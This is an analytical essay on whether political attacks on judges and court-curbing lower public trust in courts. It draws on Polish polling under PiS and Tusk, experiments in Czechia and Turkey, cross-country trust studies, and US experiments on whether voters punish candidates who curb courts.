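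In IBRiS polls, the share of Poles who "definitely" trust the courts fell from 12.9 percent in 2016 to 5.3 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to Polskie Radio (2025). Most of this decline came while PiS was in office.

### Did the campaign turn people against judges?

CBOS found no sign that the campaign turned the public at large against judges. The share of Poles with a negative attitude to judges was 23 percent three years before PiS took power, 24 percent in early 2017 and 23 percent in 2026. Throughout this period, about half the public felt neither positive nor negative about them.

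These averages could hide opposite changes among different groups, as in the American experiments. In 2026, 37 percent of PiS voters had a negative attitude to judges and only 12 percent a positive one. Among voters of Civic Coalition, the centrist party of Prime Minister Donald Tusk, the figures were 10 and 36 percent. The campaign may have caused this gap by turning PiS supporters against judges while its opponents came to support them more. But people on the right may already have disliked judges in 2012, or people who disliked judges may have moved to PiS. Only figures by party from before the campaign could show which explanation is right.

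CBOS also found that 51 percent of Poles base their views of courts and judges mainly on television and newspapers, and only 15 percent on personal experience. People who had recent contact with a court, or whose relatives or friends had, were more positive. Forty-three percent of them thought the court had done well, while only 26 percent of the general public thought well of the justice system. Hostile coverage under PiS can't be the main cause of this gap, because it was slightly larger in 2012, when the figures were 47 and 28 percent. The two figures also answer different questions, one about a particular court and the other about the justice system as a whole.

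Two Ipsos polls for OKO.press, which was critical of the government, come closest to measuring opinion before and after the campaign. They asked people to choose between two descriptions of PiS's policy toward the courts:

| Description of the policy | March 2017 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to limit the privileges of judges, who answer to no one and cannot reform themselves | 39% | 31% |
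| An unacceptable attempt to break the rule of law and take control of the judiciary | 51% | 55% |

After the billboards, three years of new laws and Duda's speeches, the share of people who accepted PiS's account of what it was doing fell by eight points, while opposition rose by four. The 2020 poll had 1,013 respondents. If the 2017 poll was about the same size, the eight-point fall is nearly four times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance, though the rise in opposition might be. Some of the people PiS lost apparently became unsure instead of joining its critics.

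Wójcik concludes that the propaganda failed, noting that even among PiS voters only 62 percent accepted the party's description. But that was twice the share among the public. This fits Nelson and Gibson's finding that criticism of courts persuades listeners who trust the critic, though some people may also have voted for PiS because they agreed with the policy.

The question was also badly suited to measuring opinion of judges. A respondent could believe both that judges were privileged and that PiS wanted to control them, but had to choose one description or decline to answer. CBOS asked a less loaded question in 2017 and got a much closer result, with 37 percent opposed to letting parliament choose the judges on the council, 33 percent in favor and 30 percent with no opinion.

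Other polls show that people thought the changes had failed. In December 2021, IBRiS found that 71.9 percent thought PiS's changes had not made courts faster, and 56.7 percent thought the changes had subordinated the justice system to the government. In January 2023, SW Research asked whether courts worked better than before 2015. Only 8.6 percent said yes, 52.8 percent said no, 18 percent said they worked equally well and 20.6 percent had no opinion. Some people who said no may have meant "not better" rather than "worse". Even Mateusz Morawiecki, the PiS prime minister at the time, had just described the judiciary as being in "a state of semi-collapse".

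Another CBOS survey dates from between December 2017 and April 2020, since Morawiecki was prime minister and Małgorzata Gersdorf headed the Supreme Court at the time. It found that 44 percent associated the changes with chaos and 33 percent with the politicisation of the judiciary. But 31 percent associated them with a fight against abuses in the judiciary, so the party's message had a substantial audience. Only 13 percent mentioned the removal of communist influence. The survey also found that 40 percent trusted Duda, compared with 25 percent who trusted the Supreme Court, although slightly more people distrusted Duda than distrusted the court.

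A campaign against judges may reduce protest without raising support for the government's policy. *The Average Citizen Vs. The Court* (2018) examines "Fair Courts" as a possible reason why protests shrank as PiS passed later laws. Doubts about judges could have kept people at home even if they disliked the government's remedy. Exhaustion would have produced the same decline, as would a belief that protest was useless once PiS controlled the Tribunal.

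### Distrust of captured courts

Polled opinion changed most on judicial independence. In Eurobarometer's surveys, the share of Poles who rated the independence of their courts and judges as good fell from 50 percent in 2017 to 23 percent in 2023. By 2025, 29 percent rated it "very bad", one of the highest figures in the EU, according to Euronews (2025).

Political capture of the courts explains this fall better than insults do. Speeches about a greedy caste give listeners a reason to dislike judges, but attitudes to judges hardly changed. People have good reason to doubt that courts are independent when a law lets politicians choose the judicial council. CBOS found a similar, smaller change when it asked whether judges decide free from outside pressure. The share who thought they always or mostly did fell from 24 percent in 2017 to 17 percent in 2022, while the share who thought they sometimes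 did rose from 38 to 49 percent. People who believe that judges are under pressure can blame whoever is applying it rather than the judges.

Such distrust is very different from a loss of diffuse support. A Pole who thinks that courts should be independent has good reason to distrust a Tribunal that PiS has packed. *Enforcement and public opinion* (Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which nine in ten Polish adults endorsed the review of public decisions by independent courts. Support for the principle was apparently strong while confidence in the actual courts was falling. Pollsters in Poland mostly ask about trust or performance, so their results cannot show how many people would have defended the courts' powers.

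In October 2020, the Tribunal outlawed most of the remaining legal abortions, setting off huge protests. Like *Dobbs* in the United States, the ruling may also have lowered opinion of the courts among people who had never paid attention to the dispute over judges. But the ruling was itself partly a result of capture, because PiS had packed the Tribunal.

### Experiments on EU criticism and sanctions

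EU institutions were among the government's main critics. In July 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber, and in October it began fining Poland €1 million a day for failing to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withheld billions of euros in funds until Poland restored judicial independence. Some scholars warned that this foreign pressure would backfire because voters might rally around their government. Others hoped that a respected outside critic would alert people who had not noticed the campaign against judges.

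Toshkov and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Poles in July 2022 and divided them into six groups. Everyone read about the Disciplinary Chamber and the fine. Five groups also read one argument each: that sanctions might lead Poland to leave the EU, that the procedure had been fair, that it had been unfair, that the EU could later use such sanctions to enforce other rules, or that most Poles valued the rule of law. Participants then rated on seven-point scales whether the sanctions were justified, whether they supported the sanctions, whether Poland should obey and whether it should pay the fine. The researchers averaged the four answers.

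The group that read no additional argument averaged 4.4, just above the midpoint, so many Poles were willing to accept their own country being punished. Four of the arguments had no clear effect. Information about how many Poles valued the rule of law raised acceptance by 0.29 (p = 0.08). Among the 926 participants who passed the comprehension checks, the increase was 0.39 (p = 0.04).

Toshkov and colleagues conclude that this information works, mainly on people already inclined to accept the sanctions, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Participants took the checks after reading the texts, so dropping those who failed could have made the groups less comparable. When the researchers accounted for party, identity and views on the EU, the two estimates shrank to 0.10 and 0.21, neither distinguishable from zero. They also tested five arguments, which made it more likely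 that one would seem to work by chance.

The experiment also does not show whether the sanctions themselves caused a backlash, because every group read about them. The 2017 American experiment had the same weakness.

Stiansen and colleagues avoided this problem with a larger experiment in June 2023, four months before the election that removed PiS from office. They divided 5,007 Poles into four groups:

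- The control group read that PiS had begun "judicial reforms", and that the Disciplinary Chamber could punish judges for criticising them.
- Another group also read that some judges and lawyers thought the changes violated the rule of law.
- A third group read instead about the EU's criticism, its fines and its withholding of funds.
- The last group read about the EU's criticism and the withheld funds together with the government's reply, which was that the criticism was politically motivated and that the changes would make courts less political, more efficient and free of corruption.

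Afterwards, participants said whether they opposed the changes, thought judges had become less independent, wanted the changes reversed and would be less likely to vote for the government because of them. None of the texts clearly changed any of the answers compared with the control group. EU criticism neither turned people against PiS nor rallied them behind it. The party's own arguments also made no detectable difference, and few other randomised studies have tested whether those arguments persuade people.

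This result does not prove that such messages never work. Half of the participants spent nine seconds or less on the text. About two-thirds already knew something about the changes, and more than half named the EU as an important critic, so the experiment gave many people information they already had. Even the control text was unflattering, because it mentioned that judges could be punished for protesting. An experiment in 2015, before anyone had heard these arguments, might have had a very different result.

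Three days after the survey began, the Commission happened to open legal proceedings over a Polish law that created a committee to investigate Russian influence. Opponents called the law "Lex Tusk" because they thought it targeted the opposition leader. This timing allowed Stiansen and colleagues to run another test, comparing people who answered before and after the announcement, using 2,878 interviews from June 5 to 12. They found no change in approval of the government or of EU institutions. Most people had probably settled their views after years of argument, as Americans seem to have done about Trump's legal troubles.

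### Why distrust grew after PiS lost office

Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 and promised to restore the independence of the courts. According to IBRiS, trust in the courts rose from 38 to 42 percent over the following year, then fell to 36 percent by September 2025. Distrust rose from 41 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2024 and 57 percent in 2025, the highest since IBRiS began asking in 2016. IBRiS had asked about the courts, but Brussels Signal's headline presented the 57 percent figure as distrust of Tusk's policies.

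Overall, the new distrust came mostly from undecided people rather than from people who used to trust the courts. Between 2023 and 2025, distrust rose by sixteen points while trust fell by only two. The share of Poles who neither trusted nor distrusted the courts, calculated from the published figures, fell from 21 percent to 7 percent. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in both directions.

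The new government could not easily undo what PiS had done. Duda refused to sign its bills on the Tribunal in 2024, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also backed by PiS, vetoed its bill on the judicial council in February 2026. Polish and European courts had ruled that the council was no longer legitimate after the 2017 changes. This cast doubt on about 3,000 judges it had nominated since then, and on every ruling they had made (Notes from Poland, 2026). A couple who settled a dispute over their house before one of these judges could not be certain that the settlement was final. The government ignored the Tribunal's rulings, and PiS rejected institutions that the government recognised.

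Some of the damage came from the conduct of Tusk's government. It had promised to separate the posts of justice minister and chief prosecutor, which PiS had merged, but failed to do so. When it couldn't change laws, it replaced prosecutors and court presidents by other means, some of which were rejected by courts under the influence of PiS appointees. Liberties (2026), a European civil liberties network, also says the government sometimes relied on measures below the level of a statute. Tusk admitted that he might take steps "not fully compliant with the law", and blamed the disorder PiS had left. In a poll reported in January 2025, 35 percent of Poles thought the rule of law had worsened under his government and 24 percent thought it had improved. A few months earlier, the World Justice Project, which ranks countries on the rule of law, had raised Poland from 36th to 33rd place. The poll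 and the ranking may differ because experts noticed the government's better intentions while the public noticed the confusion.

The most common complaint about the courts is that they are slow. When CBOS asked people in June 2026 to name the main problems in their own words, 38 percent mentioned delays and 18 percent mentioned politicisation. Only 4 percent mentioned negligence, incompetence or impunity among judges, the faults that PiS's campaign focused on. Delays were also the leading complaint in 2017, when 48 percent chose them, so they are a better explanation for low trust than for its decline. They may still have contributed to the decline. Markiewicz, the judge targeted by the online smears, said in 2025 that proceedings were getting longer on average, and that "in such a situation" one could hardly expect public trust.

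Party loyalty can explain part of the rise in distrust. PiS voters may think less of courts now that their opponents run the justice ministry. In June 2026, 72 percent of PiS voters had a negative view of the justice system, but so did 53 percent of Civic Coalition's voters, who had no such reason to distrust it. The courts may also have suffered from a general disappointment with politics. Kujawski found that trust in most institutions had fallen since 2024, by 11 points for the government and 9 points for parliament.

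The evidence best fits the view that PiS's capture of the courts, and the dispute over how to reverse it, did more harm than the billboards. The billboards promoted PiS's changes to the courts, but distrust rose fastest after the party lost power in 2023. Leaders' words still mattered after that. The government's supporters hear that thousands of judges may hold their posts unlawfully, and the opposition's supporters hear that the government is defying the Constitutional Tribunal, so both hear leaders deny the authority of judges. Court rulings support the government's position, while PiS's slogans about a judicial "caste" had no such support. But people who don't follow the legal details may still conclude that no judge in Poland is reliable, and an opinion poll would not distinguish their distrust from distrust caused by the slogans.

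The repair has since made some progress, but it has also brought further conflict. By August 2026, a new judicial council was in place, and the head of Iustitia said in Rzeczpospolita's *Mocna czwórka dla Żurka* (2026) that judges no longer faced reprisals for their rulings. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy przeciwni Berkowi w TK* (2026), nearly 60 percent of Poles that month thought choosing Maciej Berek, a former minister close to Tusk, for the Tribunal would politicise it further, and voters of every party criticised the choice.

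In the autumn, a group of Tribunal judges suspended its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and took control. Police went to the building on October 30 after one judge warned of a danger to people inside. Rzeczpospolita's *Bardzo złe wiadomości dla Tuska i rządu* (2026) reports that about half of Poles expected the government to lose support as a result. A survey of 1,134 adults found more support for the judges who had taken over than for Święczkowski, largely along party lines. But almost half took no side, with 25 percent supporting neither and 24 percent having no opinion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o TK. Polacy wskazali, kogo popierają* (2026).

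## Tests in Czechia, Turkey, Hungary and across Europe

Research outside Poland separates the effect of insulting judges from the effect of changing the laws on courts somewhat better. A Czech experiment tested unflattering descriptions of a court that no government had captured and found no detectable effect. A Turkish experiment told people about moves against their constitutional court, with or without the government's reasons. Other researchers compared trust in courts before and after the governments of Turkey, Hungary and Poland acted against the courts. Action against courts lowered trust, most clearly among people whose politics were far from the government's.

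### Unflattering descriptions of the Czech Constitutional Court

Juzgenbayev chose Czechia because its voters had lived under a populist government while their Constitutional Court stayed strong and independent. Andrej Babiš became prime minister after the 2017 election and publicly attacked the courts, but he could do little to weaken them. His party, ANO, never had enough seats to change the constitution, and it held few in the Senate, which approves Constitutional Court judges. The Court annulled several of his government's pandemic orders and upheld a law that restricted his business interests. In 2023, two years after he lost office, 62 percent of Czechs had confidence in the Court.

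He recruited participants between June and August 2023, mainly through advertisements on Meta's social networks, and 1,996 people completed the survey. They all read about a real ruling from February 2021. The Court had struck down the use of the D'Hondt method, a formula for turning votes into parliamentary seats that tends to favour large parties, because it made some votes count for more than others. The control group read a short summary in the Court's own terms. Each of the other groups read the same summary with one kind of criticism added:

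- In the populist version, the judges were unelected, and a small network of scholars at two universities had trained most of them. The law they struck down had the support of an elected majority.
- The partisan version named the party that the participant preferred, and stated that the ruling had made it harder for that party to compete in the 2021 election.
- The procedural version described how the Court had waited more than three years and then ruled unexpectedly, eight months before the election.

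Before reading, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the Court from 0 to 100. Afterwards, they answered questions about diffuse support much like Gibson's. Juzgenbayev predicted in his preregistration that every version would lower support, and that the populist version would do the most harm among men, working-class people, people without a degree and people with populist attitudes. None of the versions had a significant effect, and he found no clear sign that any of these groups reacted differently.

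ANO's voters and people with populist attitudes did support the Court much less than others, but they held these views before the experiment. As with supporters of the Alternative for Germany, it is unclear whether the rhetoric or the dislike of judges came first.

### How small an effect the Czech experiment could detect

A finding of "no significant effect" means little if the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Juzgenbayev's experiment was fairly sensitive because he had measured people's feelings about the Court beforehand. In a pilot study, those feelings correlated at 0.68 with later answers about diffuse support. Controlling for them removes much of the ordinary variation between people and makes the text's effect easier to detect.

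The table shows roughly how often an experiment like this would find effects of different sizes. The calculation includes only the 1,312 people who passed an attention check. It assumes that they were split evenly between the four groups and that Czechs' answers varied as much as Americans' did in Gibson's 2023 survey.

| True fall in support (scale from 0 to 1) | Chance of a significant result |
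|---|---|
| 0.08 | Over 99% |
| 0.04 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 11% |

The Czech experiment would almost certainly have detected a fall as large as the 0.08 that followed the law professors' political charge in 2017, so its null result is evidence against an effect of that size. It would usually have missed a fall of 0.02. A fall that small would hardly matter after one reading, but a campaign that lasted for years might produce several.

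The experiment was much less able to detect differences between groups than an overall effect. If populists made up a third of the sample, their reaction would have had to differ from everyone else's by about 0.08 to be as detectable as an overall effect of 0.04. The experiment could therefore have missed moderate reactions in opposite directions. Juzgenbayev accepts that he may have had too few participants to rule out such differences.

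His participants were also younger, better educated and more trusting of institutions than Czechs in general. He points out that people who start with high trust can lose a lot of it. But if positivity theory is right, people already loyal to a court are the hardest to turn against it, so a less trusting sample might have reacted more.

### Did the texts resemble a leader's attack?

The Czech texts differed from a real attack. No politician spoke in them, so participants had no leader's opinion to follow or reject. Every version also included the Court's legal reasoning, which a politician attacking a ruling would normally leave out or distort.

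The criticism was mild too. Czech constitutional judges are in fact unelected, and learning where they studied need not suggest that they acted in bad faith. Neither fact is as damaging as the charge that judges are "politicians in robes". The partisan version came closer to that charge, but it described the ruling's consequences and left readers to guess at the judges' motives. Supporters of small parties may also have found it hard to believe, since a more proportional system generally helps such parties.

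Information about who appointed the judges may be more harmful than a list of winners and losers. Juzgenbayev cites an experiment in Norway and Portugal in which people thought courts were less fair after reading who had appointed the judges than after reading a purely legal account of the decision. Knowing who appointed the judges gives people a reason to suspect favouritism, which such a list does not necessarily do.

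Only 4.9 percent of people in the pilot study knew a lot about the ruling and another 20 percent knew something, so most participants were not repeating opinions they had formed in 2021. But few people feel strongly about formulas for allocating seats, and a leader who wanted to anger voters would pick a ruling on migration, abortion or pensions.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a respected court can withstand a single piece of unflattering information from an anonymous source. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of Babiš's own attacks, which came from a man many Czechs had voted for. Juzgenbayev leaves open whether a longer and more intense campaign would do more damage.

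### Court-curbing and its justifications in Turkey

When Turkey's governing party, the AKP, came to power, it was in conflict with high courts that sided with the country's secular establishment. It cited their rulings against it as evidence that judges were frustrating the will of the people, then presented its own changes to the courts, including court-packing, as steps toward democracy. Turks had heard this kind of argument for many years by the time researchers tested it.

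*On motives and means* (2024) reports a survey experiment with 1,014 people, interviewed face to face. Unlike the Czech sample, this one was nationally representative. The researchers varied the form of court-curbing people heard about and the government's justification for it, then measured confidence in the constitutional court. Aydin-Cakir's conference abstract, *Court-Curbing and Public Trust in Judiciary*, appears to describe the same experiment, though it gives the number of participants as 1,200. She writes that the texts told people about an attempt to pack the constitutional court and offered various reasons for it.

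Court-curbing lowered confidence in the court, and the form it took made no difference. The justifications given for it did not change people's trust either. When a populist leader packs a court and says he is returning power to the people, the claim apparently neither reduces the loss of trust nor adds to it.

These effects depended heavily on whether people already supported the government. That fits research suggesting that people value courts for helping their own side. By that reasoning, opponents have the most to lose when a government packs a constitutional court, because the court may be one of the few institutions that can still restrain the government. Supporters may think the government is merely removing an obstacle.

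The null result for justifications is weaker evidence than the fall in confidence. Even a comparison between two halves of the sample could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, which is roughly 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 if answers varied as much as in the American survey. Comparisons between smaller groups would have been less sensitive. Because a justification always accompanies a measure, such an experiment shows whether words alter the effect of an action, but not what the same words would do if the government left the court alone.

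As in Poland, some people may have lost confidence in the court precisely because they value judicial independence.

### Trust before and after governments moved against courts

Garoupa and Magalhães found in *Public Trust in the European Legal Systems* that people tend to trust courts more in countries where the courts are independent. But comparing countries at one point in time cannot show that weakening a court lowers trust in it, because wealth or honest administration could produce both independence and trust. In 2023, the same researchers published a better test, which followed trust over time in Turkey, Hungary and Poland, where populist governments had moved against the courts.

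The researchers used difference-in-differences to analyze Eurobarometer surveys, which regularly ask people whether they trust their country's justice system. If trust falls from 50 to 42 percent in a country whose government has curbed its courts, and from 50 to 46 percent over the same period in countries whose governments have not, the method assumes that four points of the eight-point fall would have happened anyway and attributes the other four to court-curbing. This requires trust to have followed similar trends in both sets of countries beforehand. To check this, the researchers ran the analysis as if the curbing had happened midway through the earlier years, and found no effect. They also repeated the original analysis with the comparison countries weighted so that their earlier trends ran parallel to that of the country whose courts were curbed.

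Court-curbing lowered trust, but the effect was much clearer among people ideologically distant from their government. The researchers concluded that many citizens can keep trusting the justice system even when courts have become politically subservient.

Only three countries had governments of this kind, so one unusual case could change the result a lot. These governments also did many other things that might have upset their opponents, such as pressuring the media and changing election rules, and some opponents may have lost trust in all public institutions at once. The method can rule out trends shared by all European countries as explanations, but not other events in the same country at the same time.

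The pattern is almost the opposite of what Armaly found in the United States, where criticism of the Supreme Court lowered support for it among the critic's admirers. The two results are compatible because the courts were in different positions. Clinton and Trump were criticising a court that could still rule against them, and their supporters took their side. Once a government controls a court, its supporters have less reason to complain about the judges, and its opponents have good reason to distrust them. A leader who denounces a court and then captures it could therefore reduce trust in it first among supporters and then among opponents. Aydin-Cakir, Spruk and Driscoll, in *How Does Court-Curbing Affect Public Trust in the Judiciary?*, expect the same division in a study of 60 countries, with trust falling among opposition supporters but not among the government's.

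### Why Poland's courts may have lost more trust than Hungary's

How a government captures its courts may also matter. *The varying effect of court-curbing* (Aydin-Cakir, 2023) distinguishes formal methods, such as amending the constitution, from informal ones, such as removing or threatening judges without constitutional authority. Hungary relied mostly on formal methods. With its two-thirds majority, Fidesz could lawfully take control of appointments to the Constitutional Court, enlarge it from 11 judges to 15, and remove some financial laws from its jurisdiction. Poland's PiS lacked such a majority and relied more on informal methods, such as President Duda's refusal to swear in judges.

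For each country, Aydin-Cakir used synthetic control, which combines other countries into an artificial one that resembles the real country before the changes, then compares the two afterwards. Judicial independence fell much further where the government mostly used informal methods. Aydin-Cakir argues that these methods also cause more public discontent, and found that confidence in the courts suffered more in Poland than in Hungary.

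This seems to conflict with the Turkish experiment, in which the form of court-curbing made no difference. But survey respondents read a sentence or two about a measure and may not notice whether it is constitutional. Poles watched months of protests, rival claims about who was a judge, and disputes with the EU, which drew attention to the irregularities.

Comparing Hungary and Poland cannot isolate the effect of the method of capture, because the countries also differed in the strength of their opposition parties and in how much of the media the government's allies controlled. Fidesz's allies own a large share of Hungary's private press, so Hungarians may have heard less about the changes to their courts. The formal methods might have caused just as much discontent in a country with freer media.

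### Rulings that divide the public by themselves

Attacks usually follow a court defeat, and evidence from Argentina suggests that the defeat alone can divide the public. In 2013, a lower court and then the Supreme Court struck down a controversial, government-backed reform of the judiciary. Interviewers for Latinobarómetro, a survey of Latin American countries, happened to be working before and after both rulings. Gandur (2025), in *Trust in the Judiciary and Partisan Reactions to Judicial Checks*, compared people interviewed at different times.

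Government supporters interviewed after the rulings trusted the judiciary less than those interviewed earlier. Opposition supporters trusted it more, but only after the Supreme Court's ruling. Gandur argues that people learned from the rulings whose side the judges were on. Better-informed people appeared to react more strongly to the Supreme Court's ruling, which supports his argument, though he treats that evidence as only suggestive.

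If this account is right, a leader's insults may add little, because supporters would have turned against the judges as soon as they heard the verdict. That would help explain why some experiments with insults find no effect. But Argentina's government could respond to its defeats, as Trump did after the tariff ruling, so people interviewed afterwards may have heard the response as well as the verdict. Gandur's comparison shows that a ruling against a government and the argument that follows can together change trust within weeks.

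Elsewhere, rulings against governments have had varied effects on public support for courts. Juzgenbayev cites research on Kenya, where the president's supporters became much less willing to back judicial power after the Supreme Court annulled his election victory. When judges annulled elections in Zambia, the winners' supporters thought less of the elections' integrity but hardly changed their view of the courts' legitimacy.

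### Who notices a government's influence on judges

People can react to interference with a court only if they know about it. In June and July 2021, researchers surveyed people in Poland and Hungary, where the government had captured the highest constitutional court, and in Germany and the United States, where it had not. They asked people how aware they were of the court, how much they thought the president or prime minister influenced its rulings, and whether that influence was too great, too small or about right.

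| Country | Executive has no influence on rulings | Executive's influence is about right |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 35.9% | 68.7% |
| United States | 27.9% | 63.0% |
| Hungary | 17.7% | 29.2% |
| Poland | 12.9% | 25.1% |

Public impressions broadly matched what had happened. In Hungary, 70.5 percent thought the executive had a moderate or great influence on the court's rulings, as did 66.6 percent in Poland. Fewer than a tenth of Germans and Americans thought the influence was great. Most Hungarians and Poles also thought their government had too much influence.

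More than 80 percent of Poles were at least somewhat aware of the Constitutional Tribunal, while almost half of Germans described themselves as not very aware of their own, much more respected court. Some of the Poles' awareness may be due to the Tribunal's ruling eight months before the survey, which outlawed most legal abortions, and to years of public dispute about who its lawful judges were.

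In Poland and Hungary, people who were more aware of the court were more likely to think that the executive influenced it, even after accounting for party, ideology, political interest and other attitudes. In the United States and Germany the link was weak and statistically unclear. People seem to learn about a court's actual condition as they become familiar with it. This qualifies positivity theory, in which people who know courts come to respect them. Garoupa and Magalhães similarly found in their European comparison that knowing more about courts went with higher trust only if the courts were independent and accountable.

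In all four countries, people who saw more executive influence were also more likely to want less of it. The link was nearly twice as strong in Poland and Hungary as in the other two countries. This suggests that people who distrust a captured court don't do so because they have accepted the government's complaints about judges, since people who accepted those complaints would have less reason to want the interference to stop. In a choice experiment in nine European countries, Engst and Gschwend also found consistent support for the principle of an independent judiciary.

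The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that learning about interference made anyone want independent courts. People who already cared about judicial independence may simply have watched the courts more closely. The answers also depend on who is in power. In mid-2021 Joe Biden was president and Republican presidents had appointed most of the justices, so few Americans had reason to think the White House was directing the Court. They might have answered the same question about Trump very differently.

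### Experts and politicians in the Hungarian press

In *Which Elites Move Trust in Courts?*, Makszimov plans to test the influence of experts and politicians on trust in courts in Hungary, outside the laboratory. He combines about 700,000 articles published by leading Hungarian news outlets between 2010 and 2023 with questions about trust in the justice system from Eurobarometer and the European Social Survey.

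Makszimov looks for important court decisions made while a survey was under way, and compares people who answered shortly before and shortly after. Stiansen and colleagues used the same approach in Poland. Makszimov asks whether expert comments in the news narrow the gap between how supporters of different parties react to a ruling. He also asks whether years of repeated expert comment change how people see the courts. He has described this design but has not yet reported results.

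Unlike an experiment with one short text, the design measures what newspapers printed over 14 years that included the whole capture of Hungary's courts. It also has problems that an experiment avoids. Editors may quote law professors mostly in technical cases and politicians mostly in controversial ones, so a calmer public reaction might be due to the case itself. Hungarians also choose outlets that suit their politics, so an article in an independent newspaper may never reach the government's supporters. Experts can criticise rulings as well as explain them, and if Hungarians resemble the Americans in the 2017 experiment, hostile professors could lower trust more than hostile ministers do.

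### Why attacks matter more in some places than in others

These cases differ most clearly in whether verbal attacks were accompanied by action against the courts. Trust fell in countries where governments weakened the courts, and confidence fell in Turkey when people read about such measures. Verbal attacks alone had no detectable effect in Czechia, and the Turkish government's justifications did not add to the effect of its measures. But the Czech and Turkish experiments also differed in their samples, questions and speakers, so action may not be the only reason for their different results.

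A better comparison would use the several countries whose leaders insult judges but leave the courts' powers alone. Dodds et al. (2024) examined expert ratings of OECD members from 1990 to 2023. Governments often attacked judges verbally in Colombia, Israel, Italy and Turkey, but only Turkey, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia stood out on the separate measure of changes to the judiciary. Italy has had three decades of hostile rhetoric without a comparable loss of judicial power. If trust there has fallen faster among followers of the politicians who attacked judges than among other Italians, that would be much stronger evidence for the effect of words than any single experiment.

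Partisanship matters in almost every case, but which group loses trust depends on the situation. In Argentina, the government's supporters lost trust after judges had blocked the government. In Turkey, Hungary and Poland, mainly people politically distant from the government lost trust, after the government had gained the advantage. Partisanship didn't matter in Czechia, possibly because the texts named no politician and gave people no side to take.

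How well people know a court can help or hurt a leader who attacks it. A little-known court has few committed defenders, so a leader may be able to shape what the public thinks of it. When a court is attacked, the people who follow it most closely are the most likely to notice interference and object. This may be why PiS's description of its own policy lost support in Poland between 2017 and 2020, as people learned more about the changes.

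How much of this people learn depends on who controls the media. Around Turkey's elections in May 2023, researchers found that voters, especially government supporters, underestimated how far democracy and media freedom had eroded. Voters changed their beliefs when given accurate information. A government that controls the news can attack judges every day while hiding the measures it takes against them. Polls might then show stable trust in the courts even after they have lost their independence.

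Hanelt and Vincze describe how Hungary's government puts pressure on judges in ways that go unmeasured and that it can plausibly deny. For example, a private remark about a promotion may change how a judge decides the next case without attracting press coverage, causing protests or lowering support for courts in surveys.

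## Whether voters punish leaders who move against courts

A leader can gain from attacking a court even if the attack doesn't change anyone's opinion of the court. If voters dislike what the leader does to the court but re-elect him anyway, their respect for judges does little to protect it.

### The theory that backlash protects courts

Many theories of judicial independence hold, as Köker and colleagues do, that governments respect courts because they fear voters. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson quote the political scientist Georg Vanberg, who wrote that public support "provides a shield for judicial independence".

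This theory holds only if voters notice the move against the court and recognise it as a threat. They must also care about it more than about the taxes, health care and party loyalties that usually decide their votes, and enough of them must feel this way to change the result. Finally, they must unite behind a challenger, even if they detest the challenger's views.

Politicians often behave as if they had little to fear from voters. Congress passed 378 provisions that took cases away from the federal courts between 1943 and 2005, according to a count cited by Driscoll and Nelson. But leaders probably propose mainly the measures they expect voters to tolerate, and the count doesn't include those they dropped for fear of voters' reaction. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide at random which politicians move against a court.

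### American candidates who back court-curbing

Driscoll and Nelson ran two such experiments about the US Supreme Court. They expected a penalty to be especially likely there because public support for the Court had long been strong.

In August 2021, researchers showed 2,000 Americans a short text about a sitting senator. The senator belonged to the respondent's own party, to the other party, or to no stated party. He either backed a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or simply praised the Court. They then combined four answers into a score from 0 to 1: approval of the senator's position, approval of the senator, willingness to help him, and intention to vote for him.

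When the text named no party, a senator who backed the plan scored 0.14 lower than one who opposed it and 0.19 lower than one who praised the Court. These differences are substantial, although they partly reflect dislike of the plan itself, because one of the four answers in the score was about the plan. Party made a larger difference, as a senator who backed the plan scored 0.42 among people of his own party and 0.19 among people of the other party.

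The researchers also asked people to divide $1,000 in campaign donations between the senator, his challenger and a different Senate race. The table shows how the amounts changed when the senator backed the plan instead of opposing it:

| Senator's party | Senator | Challenger | Different race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −$132 | +$134 | No clear change |
| Respondent's own | −$104 | +$29 | +$75 |
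| The other party | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Respondents cut their donations to a senator of their own party who moved against the Court, but gave little of that money to his opponent. Even the third of respondents who most supported the Court did this, cutting their donation by $264, or 45 percent, and sending $237 of that to the other race. Such a senator would have less campaign money, but would be in little danger of losing his seat to the other party.

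The second experiment, in November 2019, was a conjoint study of 1,000 people recruited online. Each person saw 15 pairs of candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates differed on whether they backed curbing the Court and on four policies: college tuition, tariffs on China, background checks for gun buyers, and discrimination against LGBT people. In the first ten contests, a Democrat faced a Republican, and backing curbs on the Court made a candidate about 4 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Supporting background checks or protection for LGBT people made a candidate 13 to 15 points more likely to be chosen, and belonging to the respondent's party made a candidate about 25 points more likely.

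The share of contests that each kind of candidate won shows how rarely the Court decided the choice. The published averages imply the figures for defenders, if half the candidates took each side:

| Candidate | Backs court-curbing | Defends the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party | 59.5% | About 64% |
| The other party | 36.1% | About 40% |

A candidate who wanted to weaken the Court therefore still won about three-fifths of the choices made by people in his own party. But in an otherwise even race against a defender of the Court, he would get about 48 percent of the vote by these figures and lose. Driscoll and Nelson point out that about half of the winners of open seats in Congress get more than 60 percent, and such candidates would still win easily despite the penalty.

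Nearly all of the penalty came from the third of respondents with the highest diffuse support, who were 15 points less likely to choose a candidate who backed court-curbing. The experiment detected no penalty among the other two-thirds. The 2021 experiment had the same result when it compared candidates who backed the plan with those who opposed it.

Diffuse support therefore predicts how people choose, but only where it is strong, so its decline among Democrats matters. Both experiments took place before *Dobbs*. If fewer Democrats now support the Court strongly enough to punish court-curbing, a Democratic candidate who wants to add seats to the Court may lose fewer of the party's voters than these results suggest.

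### Choices between reforms in Europe

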